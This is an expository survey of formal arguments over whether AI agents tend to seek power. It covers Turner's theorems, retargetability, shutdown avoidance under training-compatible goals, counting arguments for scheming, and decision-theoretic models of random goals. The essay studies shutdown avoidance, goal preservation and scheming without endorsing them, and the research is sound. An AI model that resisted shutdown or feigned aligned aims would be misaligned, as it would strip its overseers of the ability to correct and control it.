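The theorems assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, however hard that policy would be to find. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give strange results. For example, there is a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win the lottery. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* also lists the assumptions that the environment is finite and that the agent can fully observe it. In most real tasks, the agent can't observe everything, and the policies that AI systems learn are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold anyway, and later work extends the theorems to decision-makers that are not optimal.

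The environment also needs suitable symmetries. Proposition 6.9 requires the copies to match step by step, so adding a corridor in front of the room on the right could break the match. Theorem 6.13 considers only long-run outcomes, but irregular randomness in the environment can still prevent the copies from matching. It applies most easily to regular environments. For example, a robot that can drive freely between three similar rooms has three matching sets of long-run outcomes.

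Rewards are assigned to individual states, and a rearrangement can move any state's reward to any other state. Ordinary goals have more structure. A robot that collects soda cans gets similar rewards in similar situations, but most rearrangements of its reward function would reward situations with nothing in common.

Finally, the theorems give every rearrangement of a reward function the same weight. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

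### Dreamland and the division into states

The predictions depend on how an observer divides the world into states. Suppose a robot can turn left into a storeroom or right into a corridor with nine laboratories, and will stay wherever it ends up. If the storeroom and the laboratories each count as one state with an independent reward, the robot turns right with probability 90 percent. If the observer instead counts nine parking places in the storeroom as separate states, each with an independent reward, the probability falls to 50 percent, although nothing about the robot or the building has changed.

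Thorstad (2024) raises a related objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He replaces the dead end in the eight-state example with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favor entering it over entering either room. With 97 Dreamland states and independent uniform rewards, a patient agent would go there about 97 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the original dead end.

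Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two unattractive choices. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then people could deal with the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, which would keep them harmlessly occupied. Or defenders could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it means giving up the idea that counting states predicts behavior, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

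A defender of the first choice could reply that telling agents about Dreamland wouldn't help much in practice, because developers want useful systems and would try to train away a preference for counting sheep. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers make some reward functions much more likely than others, and that assumption is not part of the vote.

Another reply is that Dreamland is not just a more detailed description of shutdown, because an agent in Dreamland can still choose between states and one that has shut down can't. Dividing a state more finely matters only if the agent can choose between the parts. If shutdown led at random to one of 97 states, the agent would still have only one option there.

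This reply explains why shutdown should count as a single option, but not why the options that come with survival should count as many. An agent that doesn't care which sheep it counts gains nothing from being able to choose, and it might be just as indifferent between many of the things it could do by staying on. Anyone who predicts that it will avoid shutdown has to argue that it cares about some of those differences, which means assuming something about its goals.

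### Rearranged goals and actual agents

Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's reward function reveals little about what the agent will do. He describes an agent in the eight-state example that values the dead end at 3, the lower and upper left states at 2 each, the lower and upper right states at 1 each, and the remaining states at 0. This agent will shut down, though it would go right if the values of the dead end and the upper right state were swapped. If it is patient, shutdown is strictly best under only about 19 percent of the rearrangements of these values, but the agent is still certain to shut down because it acts on the values it has.

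Thorstad considers two other ways the rearrangements might matter. One is that the agent is unsure what its reward function is. In that case, it maximizes expected reward given its uncertainty, and the rearrangements make no further difference. The other is that the agent's designers or environment could easily have given it a rearranged reward function, so an agent that prefers shutdown would be a lucky exception. Thorstad replies that this needs an argument, because designers use judgment when they choose rewards.

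Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. He values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options, at −150 and −500, raises the share of rearrangements that favor a crime from one half to three quarters, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He expects the same of a superintelligent system with reasonably good training and some ability to learn about morality.

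The comparison is persuasive about agents whose training has given them roughly the values their designers wanted. It is less persuasive to an observer who doesn't know whether training has succeeded. They still have to assign probabilities to the possible goals, so it matters how many goals favor each option and how likely training is to produce each goal.

The k/(k + 1) example can account for developers' efforts to make the agent go left. Suppose these efforts make the left state w times as likely as each of the others to have the highest reward. The agent then goes right with probability k/(k + w). If k is 99, this probability is 99 percent when w is 1, 50 percent when w is 99, and about 9 percent when w is 1,000. If k increases while w stays fixed, the agent becomes more likely to go right. Thorstad's example suggests that w could increase along with k, because someone who understands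 why robbery is wrong will probably also see what is wrong with blackmail.

The theorems can't determine w, because they don't model how training produces goals. Turner later became much more skeptical about their practical importance. In May 2023, he added notes to two of his blog posts, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* and *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets For Optimal Policies*, calling each post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In the second post's note, he explained that real policies are not optimal and that reward functions are not goals. In training, reward functions usually provide the signal that updates the network choosing the system's actions.

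## From optimal agents to trained ones

To cover agents that are not optimal, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a much weaker condition called retargetability. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter and assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The parameter might be an agent's utility function, the reward function that developers use to train a network, or just a number. Retargetability concerns how rearranging the parameter changes the procedure's choices.

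### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli explain the condition with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks the best one. It chooses death only when death has utility 10, which happens in two of the six possible orders. In each of those two, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives an order in which the agent survives. The four resulting orders are all different, so the agent survives in twice as many orders as it dies in.

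In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as {death} and {cherry, apple}. A parameter setting favors B if it makes the procedure more likely to choose an outcome in B than one in A. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if there are n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

- Each of them turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B.
- The results are all settings that the parameter is allowed to have.
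- Two different rearrangements never produce the same setting.

According to their Theorem 3.6, every orbit (the set of all rearrangements of one setting) then has at least n times as many settings that favor B as favor A. The proof counts them. If m settings in an orbit favor A, each of the n rearrangements turns them into m settings that favor B. No two of the resulting settings are the same, so at least n × m settings favor B. In the Pac-Man example, m and n are both 2.

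Turner and Tadepalli prove that the condition holds for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options, provided that B contains n suitable copies of A. Such procedures include minimizing utility, choosing better outcomes more often but not always, and satisficing, which means picking at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a set threshold. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever the utilities are, does not meet the condition.

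### Choosing at random

The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under each of the six orders, for four kinds of agent. The satisficer's threshold is 3.

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
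| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The satisficer is certain to survive under two of the orders and has an even chance under the other four, so no order makes it more likely to die than to survive.

All four agents survive two thirds of the time on average. Across the six orders, each ending has each utility equally often, so an agent that picks exactly one ending each time, based only on the utilities, picks each ending a third of the time on average. With k ways to survive and one way to die, the average survival rate is k/(k + 1), the same as for a patient optimal agent with independent rewards.

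So an observer who doesn't know which order applies can predict the maximizer's choice no better than a random one. The maximizer becomes more predictable only when the observer learns something about its utilities. An observer who learns that death has utility 0 can be certain that the maximizer will survive, but should still give survival a probability of two thirds if the choice is random.

Choosing at random meets the condition for retargetability trivially, because no parameter setting makes it favor death and so there is nothing to redirect. For the same reason, it is n-fold retargetable for every n. This doesn't make it very likely to end up in B, because the theorem concerns how many parameter settings favor B, not the probability of ending up there under each one. For example, a procedure that picks at random among 100 outcomes, 51 in B and 49 in A, favors B under every setting but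 ends up there only 51 percent of the time.

The parameter doesn't have to be a goal either. Another of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and makes Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. The procedure is fivefold retargetable because 1 can be swapped with each of the other five numbers, yet the number doesn't represent a goal. The theorem therefore requires neither goals nor competence, so a tendency to survive is not by itself evidence that a system is trying to survive.

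### What competence adds

Choosing an outcome at random is different from moving at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which requires being able to drive, and the second to turning the steering wheel randomly.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" uses the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to illustrate the difference between retargetability over actions and retargetability over outcomes. The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every first action except climbing down a ladder is fatal. An agent that picks its first action at random then dies with probability 4/5. An agent that chooses among long-run outcomes will climb down under most reward functions, because most outcomes are reachable only if it stays alive. The two kinds of retargetability lead to opposite predictions,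 and an agent needs some competence before retargetability over outcomes applies to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider whether an agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps. The game can show far more different screens outside the room than inside it, because the agent can be in more places and have more combinations of items and points. An agent that can reach any of these screens, and wants the one with the highest reward, will leave the room under most reward functions. If there are n times as many screens outside as inside, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favor leaving as favor staying.

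Real learning algorithms can't reach every screen. Suppose developers reward a program for each item it holds at the end, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards can't redirect it. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it still stays in the first room with the key, the reward for the key must be higher than the reward for the sword, and swapping the two will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much more of the game, to be even easier to redirect.

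They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, since developers want methods that can teach many different tasks. In 2022, they thought the only reason training an agent was not yet dangerous was that agents could not learn the complicated behavior needed to keep running against their designers' wishes. If they are right, more capable agents could be more predictable in one respect, because they can act on incentives that weaker agents can't. But, as with the theorems about optimal agents, predicting what a particular agent will do also requires knowing what its training makes likely.

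### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns a goal in the form of a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. They consider only goals in the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were optimal.

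For example, the game CoinRun rewards an agent for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the agent may learn to pursue either the coin or the end of the level, since both goals are compatible with its training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, a trained agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or keep running. They assume that the states the agent visited in training don't limit the rewards of states it didn't visit, so they can rearrange those rewards freely. They also assume that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can return to some other states repeatedly.

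Suppose an agent can either shut down for a reward of 10 or go to another state and stay there for a reward of 1 per step. Reaching that state takes three steps longer than reaching shutdown. If γ is 0.9, the agent would make 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29 discounted visits to it, so staying there is worth 7.29 and the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and staying is worth 72.9, so the agent keeps running. A swap like this always changes the agent's choice from shutdown to staying if the agent would make more than one discounted visit to the other state, which in this example requires γ to be above about 0.68.

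If there are n such states, then n different swaps redirect the agent away from shutdown. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, for every goal that favors shutdown, at least n favor avoiding it. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent will avoid shutdown under n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, which is 90 percent when n is 9. To treat this fraction as a probability, they assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set.

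They also make the simplifying assumptions that states and actions are finite in number, the agent is patient, and no reward is negative. The last of these matters because an agent that lost reward at every step it kept running might shut down to stop the losses. Finally, they assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

The argument also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. Suppose an agent always left a certain door closed in training. If a rearrangement puts a large reward behind the door, opening it would have been optimal, so the new reward function is no longer compatible with the agent's training. The condition holds if the new state belongs to a separate game level, but not if the agent simply never tried the door during training.

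*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that results like these can give only limited support to instrumental convergence when they depend on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment. The most doubtful assumption here is that every compatible goal is equally likely. If that were true of CoinRun, the rewards in a new level would be unrelated to those in the old levels, and the agent would be no more likely to go to the end than to any other place it could reach as easily. But it went to the end, which suggests that training makes some compatible goals much more likely than others.

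Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this more systematically. They trained agents on one task or several in a row, using over 100 different training sequences, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features were one influence on how the agents generalized. A feature can be salient to an agent without being common among the reward functions that fit its training, so drawing uniformly from those functions leaves out this effect.

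### Which goals to count

The uniform draw is an example of a counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, X is much more likely, unless there is a strong reason to expect Y. Most of the dispute is about whether training provides such a reason.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticized a counting argument that Carlsmith had discussed in his report on scheming. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share people's aims while planning to gain power for ulterior ones. According to the argument, schemers could have many different goals, whereas an AI that isn't scheming must have benign ones. There seem to be more possible schemers, so one might expect training to produce one.

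Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning gives the wrong answer about overfitting, in which a network fits its training data but does badly on new data. Suppose a network has learned to label pictures as cats or dogs, and someone shows it 20 new pictures. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to label them is completely correct. If every way were equally likely, the network would get ten right on average. Trained networks usually do much better, even though an enormous number of possible networks would fit the training data and label new pictures badly.

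They also object to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if there is no reason to favor one. As with the storeroom and the laboratories, its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. The chance of an honest AI is 1 percent if "honest" is one possibility and each of 99 secret goals is another, but 50 percent if the only possibilities are "honest" and "scheming".

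Their third objection is that an AI may have no fundamental goal separate from its behavior. Perhaps training shapes behavior first, and people then attribute goals to the AI to explain that behavior. If so, one can't predict what a network will do by drawing a goal from a list and working out the best action for that goal. Krakovna and Kramar's result would not apply, because they assume the agent learns a goal.

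Defenders of counting arguments can drop the strict version, which treats every goal as equally likely, and still use what Carlsmith calls a "hazy" one. On this version, there are many ways for an AI to scheme and still perform well in training, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless we learn more. The hazy version does not by itself avoid the comparison with overfitting, because there are also many ways for a network to perform well in training and badly afterward.

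A better reply is that engineers worked hard to prevent overfitting. Networks now do well on new data, but that doesn't mean people should have expected this before anyone knew how to achieve it. Nobody has yet developed equally reliable methods for preventing scheming. Developers can also test for overfitting by comparing a network's answers with the correct ones, but a schemer could give all the correct answers during a test.

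The reply makes the comparison with overfitting much less reassuring about scheming. But it relies on the details of how developers train and test networks, not on the number of possible goals, so someone could reject every strict counting argument and still think scheming is likely because of evidence about training.

Turner's reservations began before this dispute. He and Tadepalli noted in a footnote to their 2022 paper that training a network with rewards doesn't ensure that it will try to maximize reward in unfamiliar situations. Turner went further in notes he added to his blog posts in 2023, and by 2024 he also rejected the counting arguments for scheming.

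The retargetability theorem could in principle avoid the problem with goals. One can treat the whole training process as the procedure, the developers' reward function as its parameter, and the network's behavior as the outcome, so it would not matter whether the network had a goal. But researchers would have to find out how training responds to rearranged reward functions, most of which would be unlike any that a developer would use. Turner and Tadepalli gave only informal arguments about algorithms such as DQN and Go-Explore.

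### How traits spread in training

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a way to study training directly and explain why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures behind these changes, and they tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

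The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as trying to find out what earns reward. A simple model of this selection helps explain why.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how a trait spreads. Let s be 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies the output's probability. If the update doesn't alter which outputs have the trait, then

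change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. Biologists know this as a form of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait from one generation to the next.

For example, suppose a model ends 40 percent of its answers with a cheerful remark. Half of all its answers are correct, compared with three quarters of the cheerful ones. A training update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8. The share of cheerful answers rises from 40 percent to 0.4 × (0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 44 percent, although the developers rewarded only correct answers. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

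The first test of the equation used a small artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward was the same in every run, but a trait's correlation with good responses varied. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A trait that no response had could not spread, however well responses with it would have scored.

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the share of correct hints ranged from 10 to 90 percent across runs. The model earned reward only for correct answers. They measured how much a wrong hint pulled the model toward the suggested answer, and found that the equation closely tracked changes in this tendency during training.

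The equation is exact because it uses the probabilities from both before and after each update. This makes it useful for identifying what changed, but forecasting still requires predicting ω. That means knowing which traits go with high reward and how much an update in one environment affects the model's behavior in others.

Puria (2026) explains in *Puria's Shortform* that when a behavior earns a high reward, training reinforces the motivation behind it at the expense of other motivations the model could have acted on. The effect carries over to other tasks to the extent that they are similar.

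Suppose each training environment has its own shortcut, and one general strategy works equally well in all of them. At first, the model uses the shortcut in each environment 1,000 times as often as the general strategy. Each update in an environment multiplies the weight of that environment's shortcut by 1.1 and the weight of the general strategy by 1.1 in every environment.

After 100 updates in a single environment, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the model still uses the shortcut 1,000 times as often as the general strategy. If the same 100 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each shortcut's weight grows in only ten updates, while the general strategy's weight grows in all 100. The ratio of the general strategy's weight to each shortcut's is then 0.001 × 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5.3, so the model uses the general strategy about five times as often as the shortcut.

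The general strategy wins in this example because reinforcement in one environment carries over fully to the others. If an update in one environment didn't change how often the model used the strategy elsewhere, training in varied environments wouldn't give the strategy this advantage.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of reward-seeking and reaches a similar conclusion. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end. The boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold reduction in how common reward-seeking is at the start multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

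The starting point of training still matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" effects, in which strategies that are already common gain the most from training. There is also little evidence yet about how strongly real models come to seek reward. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward seeking, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate their result with the open model Olmo 3.

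These models describe how training causes a strategy to spread, instead of counting possible goals. A strategy's success depends on how common it is at the start of training, how much reward it earns, and how much reinforcement on one task carries over to others. Researchers can measure all three and vary them in experiments, but nobody can test whether two arbitrary reward functions are equally likely. The number of environments also matters, but developers choose these and can list them.

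Selection can also spread things other than goals. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) discusses a model of selection in which the units are "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what an AI does in particular contexts. For example, a pattern might make a robot grab trash whenever it sees some. A pattern of keeping options open could spread if it earned reward in many environments, even in a network without a definite terminal goal. A pattern of asking the user before doing anything irreversible could spread in the same way.

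Which of the two spreads more depends on what the training environments reward. People can therefore make sharper predictions from the causal account than from the count, but only if they know a lot about how developers trained the system. A pattern's effects are also less certain in a situation unlike any in training, such as a first real opportunity to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar tried to predict behavior in that situation, and the causal account does not yet provide a probability to replace theirs.

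## What can be predicted about an agent with randomly drawn goals

An observer who knows nothing about where an agent's goals came from can still assume that the agent chooses rationally, treat its goals as randomly drawn, and work out which choices are likely. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* and Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* both do this using decision theory, without the discounted rewards of an MDP. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, while Tarsney finds some truth in it, partly because they assume different things about what an agent might care about.

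### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia. A "world" in his model is a complete way that history could go, and Sia's desires give each world a number, which works like a utility. He makes three assumptions about the observer's probabilities:

- The observer expects every world to satisfy Sia's desires to the same degree, μ.
- Each world is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
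- The values of different worlds are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another.

These assumptions are meant to respect Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems get their goals at random, to see what would follow, but he doesn't argue that they really will.

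Gallow also assumes that Sia can care about its own actions. For example, if Sia wants to calculate digits of pi, it might not want to stop calculating, even to do something useful. He calls a decision "grand world" if the description of each world includes what Sia did. Two different acts can then never lead to the same world, so any act could be best for some possible desires. In a "small world" decision, the description leaves out what Sia did, so two acts can lead to the same world.

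In a single decision with no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences (Gallow's Proposition 3). This is because any desires that make act A better than act B have a mirror image around μ, in which a world that was 5 above μ is 5 below it. The mirrored desires make B better than A by the same margin, and the observer considers them just as likely as the originals.

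This limits how well an observer can predict any single decision. To choose A from a longer list, Sia has to prefer it to B, and the probability of that is one half. So the probability that she chooses any given act is at most 50 percent. Gallow also proves that in a grand world decision with n acts, she chooses each act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With four acts, each probability is between 12.5 and 50 percent.

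An act comes close to the lower limit if it could lead to any of a huge number of worlds while each alternative is sure to lead to one particular world. The act's expected utility is an average over all those worlds, so it is almost exactly μ. The act is best only if every alternative is worse than μ, and each alternative has an even chance of being worse.

When an agent has n available acts, any act with a probability above 1/n meets Gallow's weak standard for convergence. With 100 acts, 2 percent would be enough, but an observer who predicted that act would be wrong 98 percent of the time. Gallow compares this to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both picks are very unlikely.

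### Three biases

Gallow found three kinds of choices that tend to pass this test. One is choosing acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can press one of three buttons. One button leads to a particular world for certain, and each of the others leads to one of four worlds with equal probability. If the value of each world is drawn from the same normal distribution, Sia presses the certain button about 40 percent of the time and each of the others about 30 percent. The value of an uncertain button is an average of four independent draws, so it usually stays closer to μ, while the certain button is more often very good or very bad.

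Proposition 4 generalizes this to any grand world decision. It measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world, adding the squares and taking the square root. This gives 1 for the certain button and 1/2 for each of the others. The higher the number, the more likely Sia is to choose the act, all else being equal.

Gallow doubts that this bias favors the goals on Bostrom's list. Sia may not know what it will choose after improving its own mind, so self-improvement could leave more to chance. The result of a plan to eliminate humanity could also be hard to predict, because it might depend on how people responded.

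Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep its current desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Three worlds are possible: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If the values of these worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three, so it has about a 67 percent chance of keeping them.

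*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rational agents tend to preserve their goals for instrumental reasons. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't neglecting a necessary means to any goal it has. Gallow's calculation depends on Sia judging a change of goals by the desires it has beforehand. The change can be a bad choice by that standard, even if Sia has no complaint about it afterwards.

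The remaining bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If Sia is a "resolute" agent, it picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, while if it is "sophisticated", it decides again at each step, taking into account what it expects to choose later.

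If there are ten prizes, a resolute Sia has ten plans, one for each prize, and nine of them begin with waiting. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, because it would take that one if it waited. If the strengths of Sia's desires for the prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, either kind of Sia waits on the first day with probability 90 percent.

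Resolute and sophisticated agents can behave differently when a later self would abandon the plan. A resolute Ulysses could stay untied because he would stick to his plan of sailing home, while a sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't abandon it.

Gallow gives a stranger example, in which Sia wants only paperclips. A predictor that is never wrong has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it predicted that Sia would give back 1 tomorrow, and nothing otherwise. Today, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Gallow assumes that Sia chooses whichever act would be the best news about how many paperclips it will have. Sia would therefore give back the 1 tomorrow if it didn't know the prediction, but not if it did. A sophisticated Sia gives up 90 to stay ignorant, and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia gives up nothing today, gives back 1 tomorrow as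 planned, and ends up with 99. So an observer who knew exactly what Sia wants could still fail to predict its first move, because that also depends on whether Sia is sophisticated or resolute.

Keeping more choices open can also mean risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice once more. It has three plans: take the safe option now, play once and then take it, or play twice. Two of the three begin with playing, which suggests a 67 percent probability that Sia plays. With normally distributed desires, the probability is about 64 percent, partly because the plans that involve playing leave more to chance.

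### When similar worlds have similar values

The roulette result treats surviving one round and surviving two rounds as unrelated outcomes. But an agent that cared mainly about what it did in the following decades would value them almost equally. If Sia valued all the ways of surviving equally, and all the ways of dying equally, it would play only if it preferred dying to surviving. The probability of that preference is 50 percent under Gallow's assumptions.

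Commenters on a draft Gallow posted in 2023 objected to the independence assumption for this reason. The assumption also affects the bias against chance. If the values of the four worlds behind each uncertain button had a correlation of 0.5, the probability of pressing the certain button would fall from 40 to 36 percent. If Sia valued the four worlds identically, the bias would disappear.

Another commenter described an agent that can improve its technology or gather resources early and use them later to control the world more effectively, and expected most random desires to favor doing so. Gallow replied that two biases compete here, because plans that begin by gaining power may be more numerous but may also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter answered that comparing whole plans is different from comparing first actions. Any two plans might be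 equally likely to be the better one, yet almost all of the best plans might begin by improving technology. The commenter also proposed a version with no uncertainty, in which better technology makes later actions more effective without adding to their number, so neither bias applies.

A simple version of that case has a dial and ten steps. On the first step, Sia can turn the dial one notch left, turn it one notch right, or improve the machine. On each later step, it can only turn the dial left or right, by ten notches if it improved the machine and by one if it didn't. Suppose Sia wants the dial as far as possible in one direction, and the observer doesn't know which. Improving the machine lets Sia turn the dial 90 notches in either direction instead of 10, so Sia is certain to improve it.

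Now suppose every complete sequence of turns has its own independent value. Each first action leads to the same number of sequences, 2⁹ = 512, so Sia improves the machine with a probability of only one third. The machine is the same as in the first case, but there Sia cares about where the dial ends up and values nearby positions similarly. Gallow's assumptions remove this pattern, and with it most of the usual reason for wanting better technology.

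Thorstad takes Gallow to have shown that the argument for power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about what agents want. The dial example supports this, because the predicted probability rises from one third to certainty once the observer assumes something about the form of Sia's goal. But the assumption can be quite general, since the observer doesn't have to know which way Sia wants to turn the dial.

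### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney describes an agent's situation with a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, so it gives every outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. On his account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

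His "random agent" maximizes expected utility and chooses at random when options are tied. Its utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes makes a utility function no more or less likely.
- It is regular, meaning that it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small.
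- It gives probability zero to utility functions that value all outcomes equally, since an agent like that would have no goal.

Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent. He defines three grades of convergence for a choice between two positions. A type of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the one with less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

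His Propositions 1 to 4 apply these grades to four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another:

| Type of power | What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker position, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the weaker position, with room to shift probability in any direction | With probability 1 |
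| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the weaker position's lotteries with some outcomes swapped, and more | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | A copy with some outcomes swapped, with room to shift probability in any direction | More than half the time |

For example, say a traveler will go to Paris, Rome or Oslo. One travel agency sells tickets to Paris and Rome, and a second sells tickets to all three cities. If the traveler's favorite is Oslo, which has a probability of one third, the traveler chooses the second agency. Otherwise both agencies offer the favorite, and the traveler picks one at random. The traveler therefore chooses the second agency two thirds of the time. This is inclusion, which is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

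We can predict an agent's choice with certainty when one option gives a lottery in the interior of the set of lotteries that another option makes available. Suppose one travel agency sends a traveler to one of three cities, each with probability one third. A second agency lets the traveler name a city, which then has probability one half, while the other two have probability one quarter each. By naming a city at random, the traveler can get the equal lottery from the second agency too, and by changing the odds of naming each city, can shift a little probability from any city to any other. A traveler who prefers some city to another will therefore choose the second agency.

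Tarsney's proof of Proposition 2 uses this room to shift probability. If an agent prefers one outcome to another, the stronger position lets it improve on its best lottery from the weaker position by moving a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one. This raises its expected utility, so every such agent chooses the stronger position, whatever its utility function. The observer doesn't need to know how likely each utility function is, which is also why the argument may extend to some indeterminate goals.

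The options have to cover every possible outcome. If there were a fourth city that neither agency could reach, an agent that cared only about that city would have no reason to prefer the second agency.

The results are weaker when the stronger position contains only a copy of the weaker position's options with some outcomes swapped. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes. The first has probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the lottery from going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. The second has probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, which only moves more probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. An agent that prefers outcome 1 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down, so each choice has a probability of one half even though going down offers more lotteries.

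Permuted interiority rules out ties like this, but the advantage can be tiny. Suppose one agency gives Paris a probability of 80 percent, and another gives Oslo a probability of about 80 percent and allows very slight adjustments in any direction. A random agent is only slightly more likely to choose the second. If an observer knows only that a goal is strictly convergent, the probability that a random agent pursues it could be 51 percent or 99 percent.

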